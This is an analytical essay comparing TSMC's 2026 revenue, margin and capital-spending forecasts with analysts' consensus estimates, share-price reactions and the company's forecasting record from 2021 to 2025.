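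The evidence that competition influenced TSMC's expansion is mixed. In April Wei said TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, "not because of our competitor". Three months later, when Hariharan asked whether competitive pressure affected its expansion, he said TSMC considered competition whenever it thought about business. In October he said the company had no intention of leaving opportunities to others. The later two remarks fit Thompson's theory. But Wei also said in July that TSMC felt pressure from customers to expand, so their pleading may have worked better than Thompson expected.

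### What equipment makers' figures add

A chipmaker that spends more does not immediately get more machines. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It said its planned production would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Together those increases would raise capacity by 69%, and ASML was considering a further expansion.

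TSMC's own comments changed in the same direction. In July Huang said he saw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion plans because it worked with suppliers well in advance, but in October he described equipment supply as tight. The tight supply might help explain why TSMC kept its budget unchanged while raising its revenue forecast, though with less than three months left in the year, it had little time to spend more anyway.

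ASML's figures show that chipmakers as a group now want to expand faster than their suppliers can support. However, EconoTimes' *TSMC Keeps 2026 Spending Plan at Up to $64 Billion* (2026) notes that ASML supplies several chipmakers and that its outlook gives no definite information about TSMC's orders.

ASML faces a similar problem to TSMC's. EconoTimes reports that some customers have expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030 but have not placed confirmed orders. If ASML expands for them and they change their minds, it will have an empty factory, but if it waits, the shortage of machines may last longer. Larger orders from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 might have given ASML a reason to expand sooner.

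The machine shortage also weakens Thompson's remedy, at least for the next two years. He expects investment by Samsung or Intel to add to TSMC's and greatly increase the world's capacity. But all three companies buy lithography machines from ASML. As long as ASML can't fill its orders, TSMC may have to wait longer for machines if some go to new Intel or Samsung fabs.

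## Analysts' expectations and the share price

TSMC's April forecast of second-quarter revenue was 3–4% higher than analysts had expected. Its full-year forecast of growth "above 30%" was less surprising, since JPMorgan had already been expecting 35%. The shares fell 2.6% in Taipei the next day. By October it was clear that both the analysts and the company had badly underestimated TSMC's growth in 2026.

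### How providers calculate a consensus

Analysts at banks and brokerages publish forecasts of a company's revenue, margins and profit. Data providers such as Bloomberg, LSEG and Visible Alpha combine these forecasts into a consensus. The simplest consensus is an average that weights every analyst equally. LSEG's SmartEstimate gives more weight to analysts who have been more consistently accurate.

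Suppose three analysts forecast revenue of $37 billion, $38 billion and $42 billion. The simple average is $39 billion. If the third analyst has the best record and counts double, the weighted average is $39.75 billion. Providers also differ in which analysts they include and how long they keep an old forecast in the average.

Weighting the analysts' forecasts made almost no difference to the estimate of TSMC's first-quarter profit. Reuters' *TSMC quarterly profit leaps 58% to record, beats expectations* (2026) gives a SmartEstimate of NT$543.3 billion, drawn from 19 analysts. Bloomberg's *TSMC raises 2026 outlook in sign of confidence in AI demand* (Wu, 2026) gives an average of NT$542.4 billion. TSMC's actual profit of NT$572.5 billion was about 5.5% above both. It was 3.4% above the higher estimate of NT$553.4 billion in Stocktwits' *TSM Stock Spikes Overnight*.

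TSMC had published its revenue for the quarter a week earlier, so the surprise was almost entirely in the margins. *Greater N3 capacity expansion* (2026), a note from the Taiwanese brokerage KGI, puts the operating margin of 58.1% about 3 percentage points above consensus. On the same revenue, a margin of 58.1% instead of 55.1% raises operating profit by 5.4%, enough to explain the whole difference between actual net profit and consensus. KGI's own profit forecast was in line with the result.

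### The second-quarter forecast against expectations

In April, Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM/2330 TT) provides guidance (TWD)* listed expected second-quarter revenue of $38.1 billion, along with expected margins, while MacroMicro listed $38.4 billion. TSMC's entire guidance range was above both estimates.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Expected | Midpoint of TSMC's forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
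| Revenue (Newsquawk) | $38.1 billion | $39.6 billion | +$1.5 billion (3.9%) |
| Revenue (MacroMicro) | $38.4 billion | $39.6 billion | +$1.2 billion (3.1%) |
| Gross margin | 64.1% | 66.5% | +2.4 points |
| Operating margin | 55.3% | 57.5% | +2.2 points |

Neither source names its data provider, and MacroMicro misuses the term at least once, describing TSMC's own first-quarter revenue forecast of $34.6–35.8 billion as the market's expectation. But KGI reports a consensus of 6–7% growth from the first quarter, which works out at $38.1–38.4 billion, so the two figures are probably both sound.

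Multiplying analysts' expected revenue by their expected operating margin gives an operating profit of $21.1 billion. The midpoints of TSMC's forecast give $22.8 billion, which is 8% more. Higher revenue and a higher margin account for about equal parts of the difference.

TSMC's revenue forecast was a more informative surprise than its gross margin forecast. Analysts had predicted a second-quarter margin of 64.1% before they knew that the first-quarter margin was 66.2%. Once TSMC published the first-quarter figure, their prediction implied a fall of about 2 points for no obvious reason, so part of the difference between it and TSMC's forecast was already expected by the time of the call.

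Analysts expected slower growth. JPMorgan forecast 6–8% because it thought N3 capacity would prevent anything faster. KGI's *1Q26 preview* (2026), published a week before the call, forecast 6.8%. KGI cited reduced orders from Qualcomm, which designs smartphone chips, and problems with N2 yields, the share of working chips on each wafer. It expected strong demand for N3 and advanced packaging to make up for both.

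### Whether "above 30%" was news

JPMorgan's forecast of 35% growth appeared on 3 April, almost two weeks before the call. Zhitong Finance's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) attributes the forecast to JPMorgan in its text, although its headline names Morgan Stanley. JPMorgan also expected growth of 30% in 2027. Nomura had forecast 31.4% for 2026 even earlier, before TSMC gave any guidance for the year, according to TrendForce.

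On the morning of the call, the market commentator Dan Nystedt, summarizing media reports, wrote that some of the "loftier expectations" were for TSMC to raise its target to 35% (republished in AI Gossip, 2026). TSMC's "above 30%" was a modest increase by that standard.

The average analyst was less optimistic, though it is hard to tell by how much. Zhitong Finance's *Taiwan Semiconductor's performance and guidance both exceeded expectations, Morgan Stanley remains bullish* (2026) puts the general expectation for full-year growth before the call at 25–28%. That seems low, because most analysts would then have expected less than the "close to 30%" that TSMC had forecast in January. If second-quarter revenue matched the $38.1 billion they expected, full-year growth of 28% would require second-half growth of only 24%. Some of the forecasts behind the figure may have been out of date.

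After the call, AllMind AI's *TSM's AI Boom Continues* put the consensus for 2026 revenue at $160.67 billion, up 31.2%. If analysts had previously forecast growth of 25–28%, they raised their forecasts only enough to exceed TSMC's new minimum.

TSMC's full-year growth forecast of "above 30%" probably surprised the average analyst, but it was lower than the best-informed forecasts. The timing was also mildly surprising, since JPMorgan had thought TSMC might not raise its annual forecast until July. The second-quarter forecast, which exceeded JPMorgan's and KGI's predictions, was stronger evidence of faster growth.

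### Capital spending before the April call

The biggest surprise about the 2026 budget had come in January. KGI's *Outstanding guidance* (2026) puts the consensus before that month's call at $46–50 billion, while TSMC's budget was $52–56 billion. Even Fubon and Morgan Stanley, which TrendForce cited as expecting a jump in spending, had forecast $50–52 billion, possibly more.

In April, by contrast, investors had largely anticipated the move toward $56 billion in spending. Nine days before the call, TrendForce's *TSMC March Revenue May Hit Record High* (2026) cited institutional investors who already expected spending near the upper end of the range.

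Some analysts also hoped for a three-year spending figure. JPMorgan forecast $190 billion from 2026 to 2028, up from the $150 billion or more it had expected in January. Nystedt summarized media reports that TSMC would announce $190–200 billion, with $56 billion in 2026, $65 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. TSMC said only that spending would be "significantly higher" than in the previous three years, a phrase it had used in January.

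### The fall in April

TSMC's shares closed at a record NT$2,085 in Taipei on 16 April, shortly before the call, up 6.6% from NT$1,955 on 9 April. On 17 April, the first day Taipei investors could respond to the call, the shares fell NT$55, or 2.6%, to NT$2,030 (Chiang, 2026, *TSMC Drops 55 NTD, Taiwan Stocks Fall 327 Points*). The fall erased about two-fifths of the previous week's gain.

TSMC's New York-listed shares moved first because that market opened after the call. They had closed at $375.10 on 15 April and rose by more than 1% overnight when the results came out. In early trading on 16 April they were down by more than 2%, according to Stocktwits' *TSMC's Upbeat Q1 Earns It A New Price Target*. At one point that day they were down by about 3.1%, to roughly $363.

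The fall in Taipei was specific to TSMC. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex's gains eroded as TSMC falls to negative territory* (2026) reports that a NT$30 drop in TSMC's shares on 20 April took about 240 points off the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index. At the same ratio, the NT$55 fall on 17 April would have taken off 440. The index lost only 328, so the other shares in it must have risen overall.

Commentators offered several explanations, all of them conjecture, since none had evidence of why particular investors sold:

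- **Profit-taking.** Focus Taiwan said investors had "sold on news". Kevin Su, an analyst at Hua Nan Securities, noted that the stock had soared in the preceding sessions.
- **The war in the Middle East.** AllMind AI's *TSMC shares fall amid profit-taking after record Q1 earnings* adds worries about supplies of helium and bromine.
- **Limits to growth.** MetaTrader's *Profit Jumped 58% at Taiwan Semi*, a copy of a Barchart article, mentions tight capacity, heavy capital spending and the possibility that the share price already reflected AI demand.

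Profit-taking fits the evidence best, because the shares had risen quickly and the fall was small. Fear of shortages fits less well, because a lack of helium would have hurt other chip companies too. Chiang reports that smaller electronics shares traded actively that day and helped lift Taiwan's over-the-counter index to a record.

Disappointment may also have played a part. Some investors had hoped for a 35% growth target and a $200 billion spending plan, and they got neither. KGI had warned a week earlier that high valuations could make investors less tolerant of missed expectations. But this too is conjecture, and TSMC had beaten the published consensus on every measure for the second quarter.

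Most analysts became more optimistic as the price fell. KGI raised its target price, the level it expects the shares to reach, from NT$2,420 to NT$2,600, and Needham raised its target for the New York shares from $410 to $480. Goldman Sachs set a target of NT$2,750, according to GMT8 Press (2026). Morgan Stanley expected the shares to rise 3–5% in the short term, but it was wrong for at least the first few days. The shares closed slightly lower again on 20 April, at NT$2,025.

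Two views were more reserved. Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* left its estimate of fair value at NT$2,700 because the results changed little about the long term. Morningstar thought the shares were cheap because investors worried too much that Intel's packaging would attract TSMC's customers. Tsai Ming-han, a financial analyst interviewed in TaiwanPlus' *AI Demand Lifts TSMC to Record Quarterly Earnings* (2026), saw very limited room for further growth and warned of a pullback. The shares fell the next day but rose to NT$2,470 over the next three months.

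### July: a larger budget and high hopes

The July spending plan surprised analysts much more than April's had. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) gives a consensus of $53.6 billion from Visible Alpha, a data provider owned by S&P Global. The midpoint of TSMC's new $60–64 billion range was $8.4 billion, or 16%, above that.

That consensus is surprisingly low. TSMC had said in April that it would spend toward the high end of $52–56 billion, but three months later the average forecast was still below the middle of that range. KGI's preview of 1 July, *2Q26 財報與法說預覽* (2026), was closer to TSMC's guidance, forecasting $55–56 billion. Visible Alpha's average may have included old forecasts, or some analysts may have doubted that equipment would arrive in time.

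TSMC's third-quarter revenue forecast was also above expectations. KGI's note of 16 July gives a Bloomberg consensus of NT$1,388 billion, or $43.4 billion at the exchange rate TSMC assumed. Visible Alpha's average before the call was about $43.9 billion. The midpoint of TSMC's forecast, $45.2 billion, was 3–4% above these estimates, a margin similar to April's.

Net profit for the second quarter was 13% above the Bloomberg consensus of NT$624.4 billion, but most of the difference came from the gain on Vanguard shares. Operating profit, which the gain did not affect, was only 3.2% above consensus.

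Even so, the shares fell after the results. Qasim and Tyagi attribute the fall to the higher capital spending and to TSMC's warning that N2 would lower its margins. More spending reduces the cash left for shareholders in the near term, so analysts cut their forecasts of free cash flow. As in April, this explanation is an inference from the timing.

TSMC reported a second-quarter gross margin of 67.7%, which beat the Bloomberg consensus of 67.1% but could still disappoint investors. Dolphin Research (2026) says that "buy-side" investors, the funds that own shares, had raised their expectations above the published forecasts, in some cases to 69% or more. KGI had forecast 68.7% and titled its Chinese-language note "A perfect score, but the market expected more". Such private expectations matter to the share price, but no provider publishes a reliable average of them.

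KGI wrote that the 66% midpoint of the third-quarter margin forecast was below the market's expectations, but the Bloomberg consensus in the same note was 65.9%. KGI was presumably referring to what optimistic investors hoped for.

### October: a smaller surprise in profit

TSMC's third-quarter net profit was NT$763.1 billion, against an LSEG forecast of NT$746.3 billion from 16 analysts (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). Profit exceeded the forecast by 2.2%, compared with 5.4% in April.

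Analysts had more information this time. China Money Network's *TSMC to Announce Third Quarter Financial Results, Analysts Expect Record Profits* (2026) attributes the NT$746.3 billion to a SmartEstimate that Reuters reported on 12 October, four days after TSMC published its September revenue. That revenue brought the quarter's total to NT$1.49 trillion, about 2% more than the NT$1.46 trillion analysts had expected. Analysts who had updated their forecasts only had to estimate margins and other income.

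The fourth-quarter forecast was well above what analysts had expected in July. After that month's call, Visible Alpha's averages were $171.6 billion for the year and $45.4 billion for the third quarter. Subtracting the first half gives their implied forecast for the fourth quarter:

171.6 − 76.1 − 45.4 = $50.1 billion

The midpoint of TSMC's October forecast, $53.3 billion, was 6% higher. The surprise on the day was smaller than that, because analysts had probably raised their fourth-quarter forecasts after strong sales in August and September.

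The shares closed 2% lower in Taipei on 15 October, before TSMC announced the results, so the fall can't have been a response to its forecast. Al-Eqtisadiah's *«تي إس إم سي» التايوانية تتوقع نمو الإيرادات 61% في الربع الرابع* (2026) links it to a wider drop in technology shares, as investors feared that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates further. Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix fell by more than 10%.

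### Whether analysts or TSMC came closer

TSMC's quarterly forecasts were more accurate than the ones analysts made before each call.

| 2026 | Analysts before TSMC's forecast | Midpoint of TSMC's forecast | Analysts later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $38.1–38.4 billion | $39.6 billion | $40.0 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $43.4–43.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $45.4 billion | $46.7 billion |

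The later figure for the second quarter comes from MarketBeat (2026) and predates the July results. By then analysts could use TSMC's monthly revenue reports, so foresight contributed little to their accuracy. The later figure for the third quarter is Visible Alpha's average just after the July call. It was only $0.2 billion above the midpoint of TSMC's forecast, although TSMC had exceeded its midpoint in each of the previous five quarters, usually by a larger amount.

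Estimates for the full year also followed the company's forecasts.

| Analysts' average | Revenue in 2026 | Growth | TSMC's forecast at the time | Below the $176.1 billion implied in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the April call | $160.7 billion | 31% | above 30% | $15.4 billion |
| Before the July call | about $164.8 billion | 35% | above 30% | $11.3 billion |
| After the July call | $171.6 billion | 40% | slightly above 40% | $4.5 billion |

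The April average and the two July averages come from different providers, so the increase between them is approximate. The early July figure is Visible Alpha's later average with the 4.1% increase removed. The Bloomberg consensus in KGI's note, NT$5,237 billion (about $165 billion), supports this figure.

Analysts were slightly closer than TSMC in April, but only because their estimate was just above the company's minimum. They did better in the following months, when their average estimate rose by roughly $4 billion without a new annual forecast from TSMC. The July call then raised the average by almost $7 billion, to practically the same level as TSMC's new minimum of $171.4 billion.

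KGI's preview forecast growth of nearly 40%, but almost certainly in NT dollars, so it probably did not predict the July increase. Its revenue forecast before the call was NT$5,279 billion, 38.6% more than in 2025, which is equivalent to growth of about 36% in US dollars. That was a little above the average and about 4 points below the minimum TSMC announced two weeks later.

JPMorgan's 35% was the most accurate of the named April forecasts but was still about $11 billion too low. The bank expected wafer shipments to grow by 8% in 2026 and the average wafer price by about 20%, with supply as the main limit on growth. The shipment forecast seems to have been the main error. Qasim and Tyagi report that TSMC shipped 4.8% more wafers in the second quarter than analysts expected, while the average price was below expectations. Factory utilization was 96.6%, about 4 percentage points higher than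 expected.

Analysts overestimated revenue from only one of the leading nodes, N2. Its second-quarter revenue was about half of Visible Alpha's consensus, which fits KGI's warning in April that N2 would fall slightly behind schedule. N3 and N5 revenue beat expectations by 4% and 6%, which more than made up for the shortfall. Analysts were right that TSMC was short of capacity, but they underestimated how many more wafers it could get out of its existing factories.

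## TSMC's yearly forecasts from 2021 to 2025

TSMC's April forecast of full-year revenue growth was too low in four of the five years from 2021 to 2025, by between 4.5 and 11 percentage points. In 2023 it was about 5 points too high. The minimum TSMC set in April 2026 was also too low, and if revenue grows by 44%, the gap between forecast and result will be wider than in any of those years.

### Turning phrases into numbers

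Readers differ on which numbers TSMC's growth phrases stand for. In January 2022 the company forecast growth in the "mid-to-high 20s". Shen's *TSMC expects even stronger growth for 2022* gave this as 25–29%, and TelecomLead's *TSMC raises 2022 revenue growth forecast* gave it as 26–29%.

In the errors calculated below, "low" means a last digit of 1 to 3, "mid" means 4 to 6 and "high" means 7 to 9, and the forecast is the middle of the resulting range. "Mid-to-high 20s" therefore means 24–29%, or 26.5%. Words such as "around" and "close to" make no difference, so "close to mid-20s" counts as 25%. The forecast for 2023 was "slight growth", with no number, so the 2% used here is an assumption. Other reasonable readings would change most of the errors by about a percentage point.

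### Four low forecasts and one high one

All growth rates in this table are in US dollar terms. The October 2023 figure is calculated from the fourth-quarter range TSMC published that month.

| Year | January | April | July | October | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | mid-teens | around 20% | above 20% | about 24% | +24.9% |
| 2022 | mid-to-high 20s | high end of mid-to-high 20s, or more | mid-30s | mid-30s | +33.5% |
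| 2023 | slight growth | low-to-mid single-digit decline | decline of around 10% | decline of about 9% | −8.7% |
| 2024 | low-to-mid 20s | low-to-mid 20s | slightly above mid-20s | close to 30% | +30.0% |
| 2025 | close to mid-20s | close to mid-20s | around 30% | close to mid-30s | +35.9% |

The next table subtracts the January and April forecasts from actual growth. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.

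| Year | January forecast | Error | April forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15% | +9.9 points | 20% | +4.9 points |
| 2022 | 26.5% | +7.0 points | 29% | +4.5 points |
| 2023 | 2% | −10.7 points | −3.5% | −5.2 points |
| 2024 | 23.5% | +6.5 points | 23.5% | +6.5 points |
| 2025 | 25% | +10.9 points | 25% | +10.9 points |
| Average, ignoring direction | | 9.0 points | | 6.4 points |

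In 2021, 2022 and 2023, TSMC changed its forecast in April, closing a third to a half of the gap between the January forecast and the actual result. In 2024 and 2025 it did not change the forecast until July. April 2026, when it made only a small change to the wording, was more like 2024 and 2025.

As in 2026, the October forecasts were mostly arithmetic. TSMC calculated its 24% growth forecast for 2021 from the midpoint of its fourth-quarter range, according to AllMind's transcript, *TSM Q3 2021 Earnings Call*. Actual growth was within about 1.5 points of the October forecast in all five years. It fell short only in 2022, when growth was 33.5%, according to TSMC's *2022 Business Overview*. Fourth-quarter revenue that year was near the bottom of the forecast range, an early sign of the slump that followed.

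### The slump of 2023

TSMC's January forecast for 2023 revenue was too high, and the company cut it twice, so TSMC does not always forecast low.

On the *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022) in October 2022, Wei said he expected 2023 "to be a growth year". By January the company expected only a slight increase for the year, with first-half revenue down by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. If first-half revenue fell 7%, for example, second-half revenue would have had to rise about 10% from a year earlier for full-year revenue to grow 2%, but it actually fell 8%.

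Some outsiders doubted the recovery from the start. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Says They Will Sidestep The Recession* expected the second quarter to be as poor as the first, but it was worse, with revenue down another 6%.

The main cause was that TSMC's customers had built up large stocks of chips, and a company that is running down its stock orders fewer chips than it sells. On TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei said these stocks had kept growing in late 2022 and ended the year much higher than he had expected. China's reopening after the pandemic had also lifted demand less than he had hoped.

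In July TSMC cut the forecast again, to a decline of around 10%, because customers planned to keep reducing their stocks into the fourth quarter. Demand for AI chips was already rising, but Wei said it was "not enough to offset the overall cyclicality". TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) puts AI processors at only about 6% of revenue. Revenue for the year fell slightly less than the July forecast.

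TSMC does not always forecast low, as 2023 showed. Its close contact with customers did not prevent a large error, because the customers themselves misjudged how many chips they needed. AI chips were then too small a business to offset the decline in sales. They have since become so large a business that a similar inventory correction among AI customers would probably do more damage than the 2023 correction.

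### 2025, the closest comparison

TSMC forecast growth close to the mid-20s percent in both January and April 2025, then raised its forecast by about 5 percentage points in July and another 5 in October. As in 2026, strong demand for AI chips drove the increases.

The April 2025 forecast also resembled the one a year later in what it implied for the second half. Growth of 25% would have brought 2025 revenue to $112.6 billion. Subtracting first-quarter revenue and the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast leaves the second half:

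112.6 − 25.5 − 28.8 = $58.3 billion

TSMC's forecast implied that year-over-year revenue growth would slow sharply in the second half of 2025, to 16% from 37% in the first half. Second-half revenue actually grew 33%, to $66.8 billion. The minimum in TSMC's April 2026 forecast also implied a slowdown.

The second half of the year accounted for 87% of the error in 2025 and, based on the October forecast, 96% in 2026. The two errors are also closer in size when measured relative to forecast revenue than in percentage points. Revenue in 2025 was 8.7% higher than the April forecast implied, and 2026 revenue would be 10.6% above the April minimum under TSMC's October forecast.

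TSMC had an unusual reason for caution in April 2025, because the United States had announced sweeping tariffs two weeks before the call. In October, TSMC was still warning about tariffs, although it had seen no change in customers' behavior. But Wei also said then that AI demand was stronger than the company had thought three months earlier, so at least part of the increase was unexpected.

Surprise is a weaker explanation for 2026. TSMC's previous April forecast had been far too low because it implied a slowdown in the second half, and the company then issued another forecast of the same kind. That looks more like habitual caution, although TSMC may have thought a second year of such fast growth was unlikely.

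### The record of quarterly ranges

TSMC's quarterly forecasts give a larger sample than its annual ones. From the first quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2026, revenue was above the forecast range 12 times, within it 11 times and never below it.

| Year | Above the range | Within the range | Below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
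| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, three quarters | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Revenue was above the range in nine of the last 12 of these quarters, though in one of the nine, the fourth quarter of 2023, it was only $0.02 billion above. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 matched the top of the range exactly, which counts as within it.

TSMC's revenue stayed within its forecast ranges even during the slump. It came closest to missing in the first quarter of 2023, when revenue was $16.72 billion and the range TSMC (2023) had forecast in January was $16.7–17.5 billion.

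The bias is clearer when revenue is compared with the midpoints. Revenue was above the midpoint in 20 of the 23 quarters, almost exactly on it in one and below it in two. If revenue were equally likely to fall above or below the midpoint, the chance of 20 or more results above it out of 22 would be about 1 in 16,500. Neighboring quarters tend to miss in the same direction, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

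### Caution, uncertainty and surprise

Deliberate caution best explains the quarterly record. When TSMC issues a quarterly forecast, the quarter is already two weeks old and many of the wafers it will sell are in production. TSMC should therefore be able to forecast without a consistent error, so if revenue beats the forecast range this often, the company probably expects it to.

*Does the Midpoint of Range Earnings Forecasts Represent Managers' Expectations?* (Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker, 2014) examined earnings forecasts that US companies gave as ranges from 1996 to 2010. It found that managers' true expectations were close to the top of the range, especially in the later years, and that analysts barely corrected for this. The likely reason is that a disappointing result hurts managers more than a pleasant surprise helps them. TSMC's revenue ranges fit this pattern, though the study covered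 profits rather than revenue.

*The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes a related pattern at US companies from 1984 to 2001. Analysts tended to start the year too optimistic and then lower their estimates to a level the company could beat, especially where the company or its insiders sold shares after the results. TSMC fits this pattern less well because it raised its own forecasts during four of the five years. It also pays for its factories with cash from its operations, so it has less need for a high share price at any particular moment.

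TSMC's caution in its quarterly guidance is too small to explain the errors in its annual forecasts. In 2025 its revenue beat the midpoints of its four quarterly ranges by a total of $3.0 billion, or about 3 percentage points of annual growth. Its April forecast for full-year growth was too low by 11 points. The other 8 points came either from greater caution about distant quarters or from demand that TSMC did not foresee.

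Changes in TSMC's forecasts for the whole industry suggest that unforeseen demand mattered a great deal, at least in 2021. On TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Wei expected worldwide foundry revenue to grow by about 10% that year. The forecast rose to 16% in April, according to AllMind's *Q1 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, and to about 20% in July, according to TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). That 10-point increase is as large as the error in TSMC's January forecast of its own growth. In January 2023, TSMC expected the foundry industry to shrink by 3%, according to the call summary from AI Gossip, but by July it expected a decline in the mid-teens. TSMC has little reason to disguise its view of the whole industry, so it probably misjudged the market in both years.

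TSMC underestimated AI by even more. In July 2023, it forecast that AI processors would grow from about 6% of its revenue to a low-teens percentage in five years. They passed that level within two and a half years. In 2025, AI accelerators alone made up a high-teens percentage of revenue, and that figure excludes the CPUs that TSMC had counted in 2023.

TSMC's longer-term forecasts were also too low. In January 2021 it expected revenue to grow by 10–15% a year from 2020 to 2025, and in July it expected growth near the top of that range. Revenue actually grew by an average of about 22% a year, despite falling in 2023. In 2025 it was about a third higher than it would have been with growth of 15% a year.

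Uncertainty can produce errors in both directions without deliberate bias. A forecaster who is unsure how long a boom or slump will last is wise to predict something between current conditions and the usual growth rate. Such forecasts turn out too low in booms and too high in slumps, as TSMC's did. Its long-term growth target in 2022 and 2023, for example, was 15–20% a year. The January forecast was above that range in 2022 and below it in 2023, and both times actual growth was further from the range than the forecast.

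Exchange rates explain almost none of the annual error, because the tables give both forecasts and results in US dollars. They matter only if a reader compares a US-dollar forecast with an NT-dollar result. Revenue in 2021 grew by 24.9% in US dollars, according to TSMC's *2021 Business Overview*, but by 18.5% in NT dollars, according to TSMC (2022). Compared with the NT-dollar figure, the January 2021 forecast would seem only 3.5 points too low instead of 9.9. In 2022 revenue grew by 42.6% in NT dollars, according to TSMC (2023), and the same mistake would more than double the error, to 16 points.

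The currency matters more for margins, as in the third quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2022, gross margin was 1.1 percentage points above the top of the forecast range. TSMC's *Q2 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022) attributes about 0.9 points of the difference from the forecast to a weaker NT dollar.

### How little five years can prove

Four of TSMC's five forecasts were too low, which is weak evidence of bias. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four of five would be too low 19% of the time. The five years are also not independent. They cover the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, the slump of 2023 and the AI boom of 2024 and 2025, so they are closer to three observations than five.

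The size of the bias is just as uncertain. Counting 2023 as negative, the average April error was 4.3 points. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +12 points, so TSMC's April forecasts may have no bias. The quarterly record is much stronger evidence of caution, but it can't show how cautious TSMC's full-year forecasts are.

A reader in April 2026 could have added that average error to TSMC's minimum growth forecast and expected growth of about 34%. Adding the 2025 error instead would have given 41%, close to the forecast TSMC made in October, but that choice assumed the AI boom would continue. In April 2023, the same method with the 2022 error would have given growth of 1%, but revenue fell by 8.7% that year.
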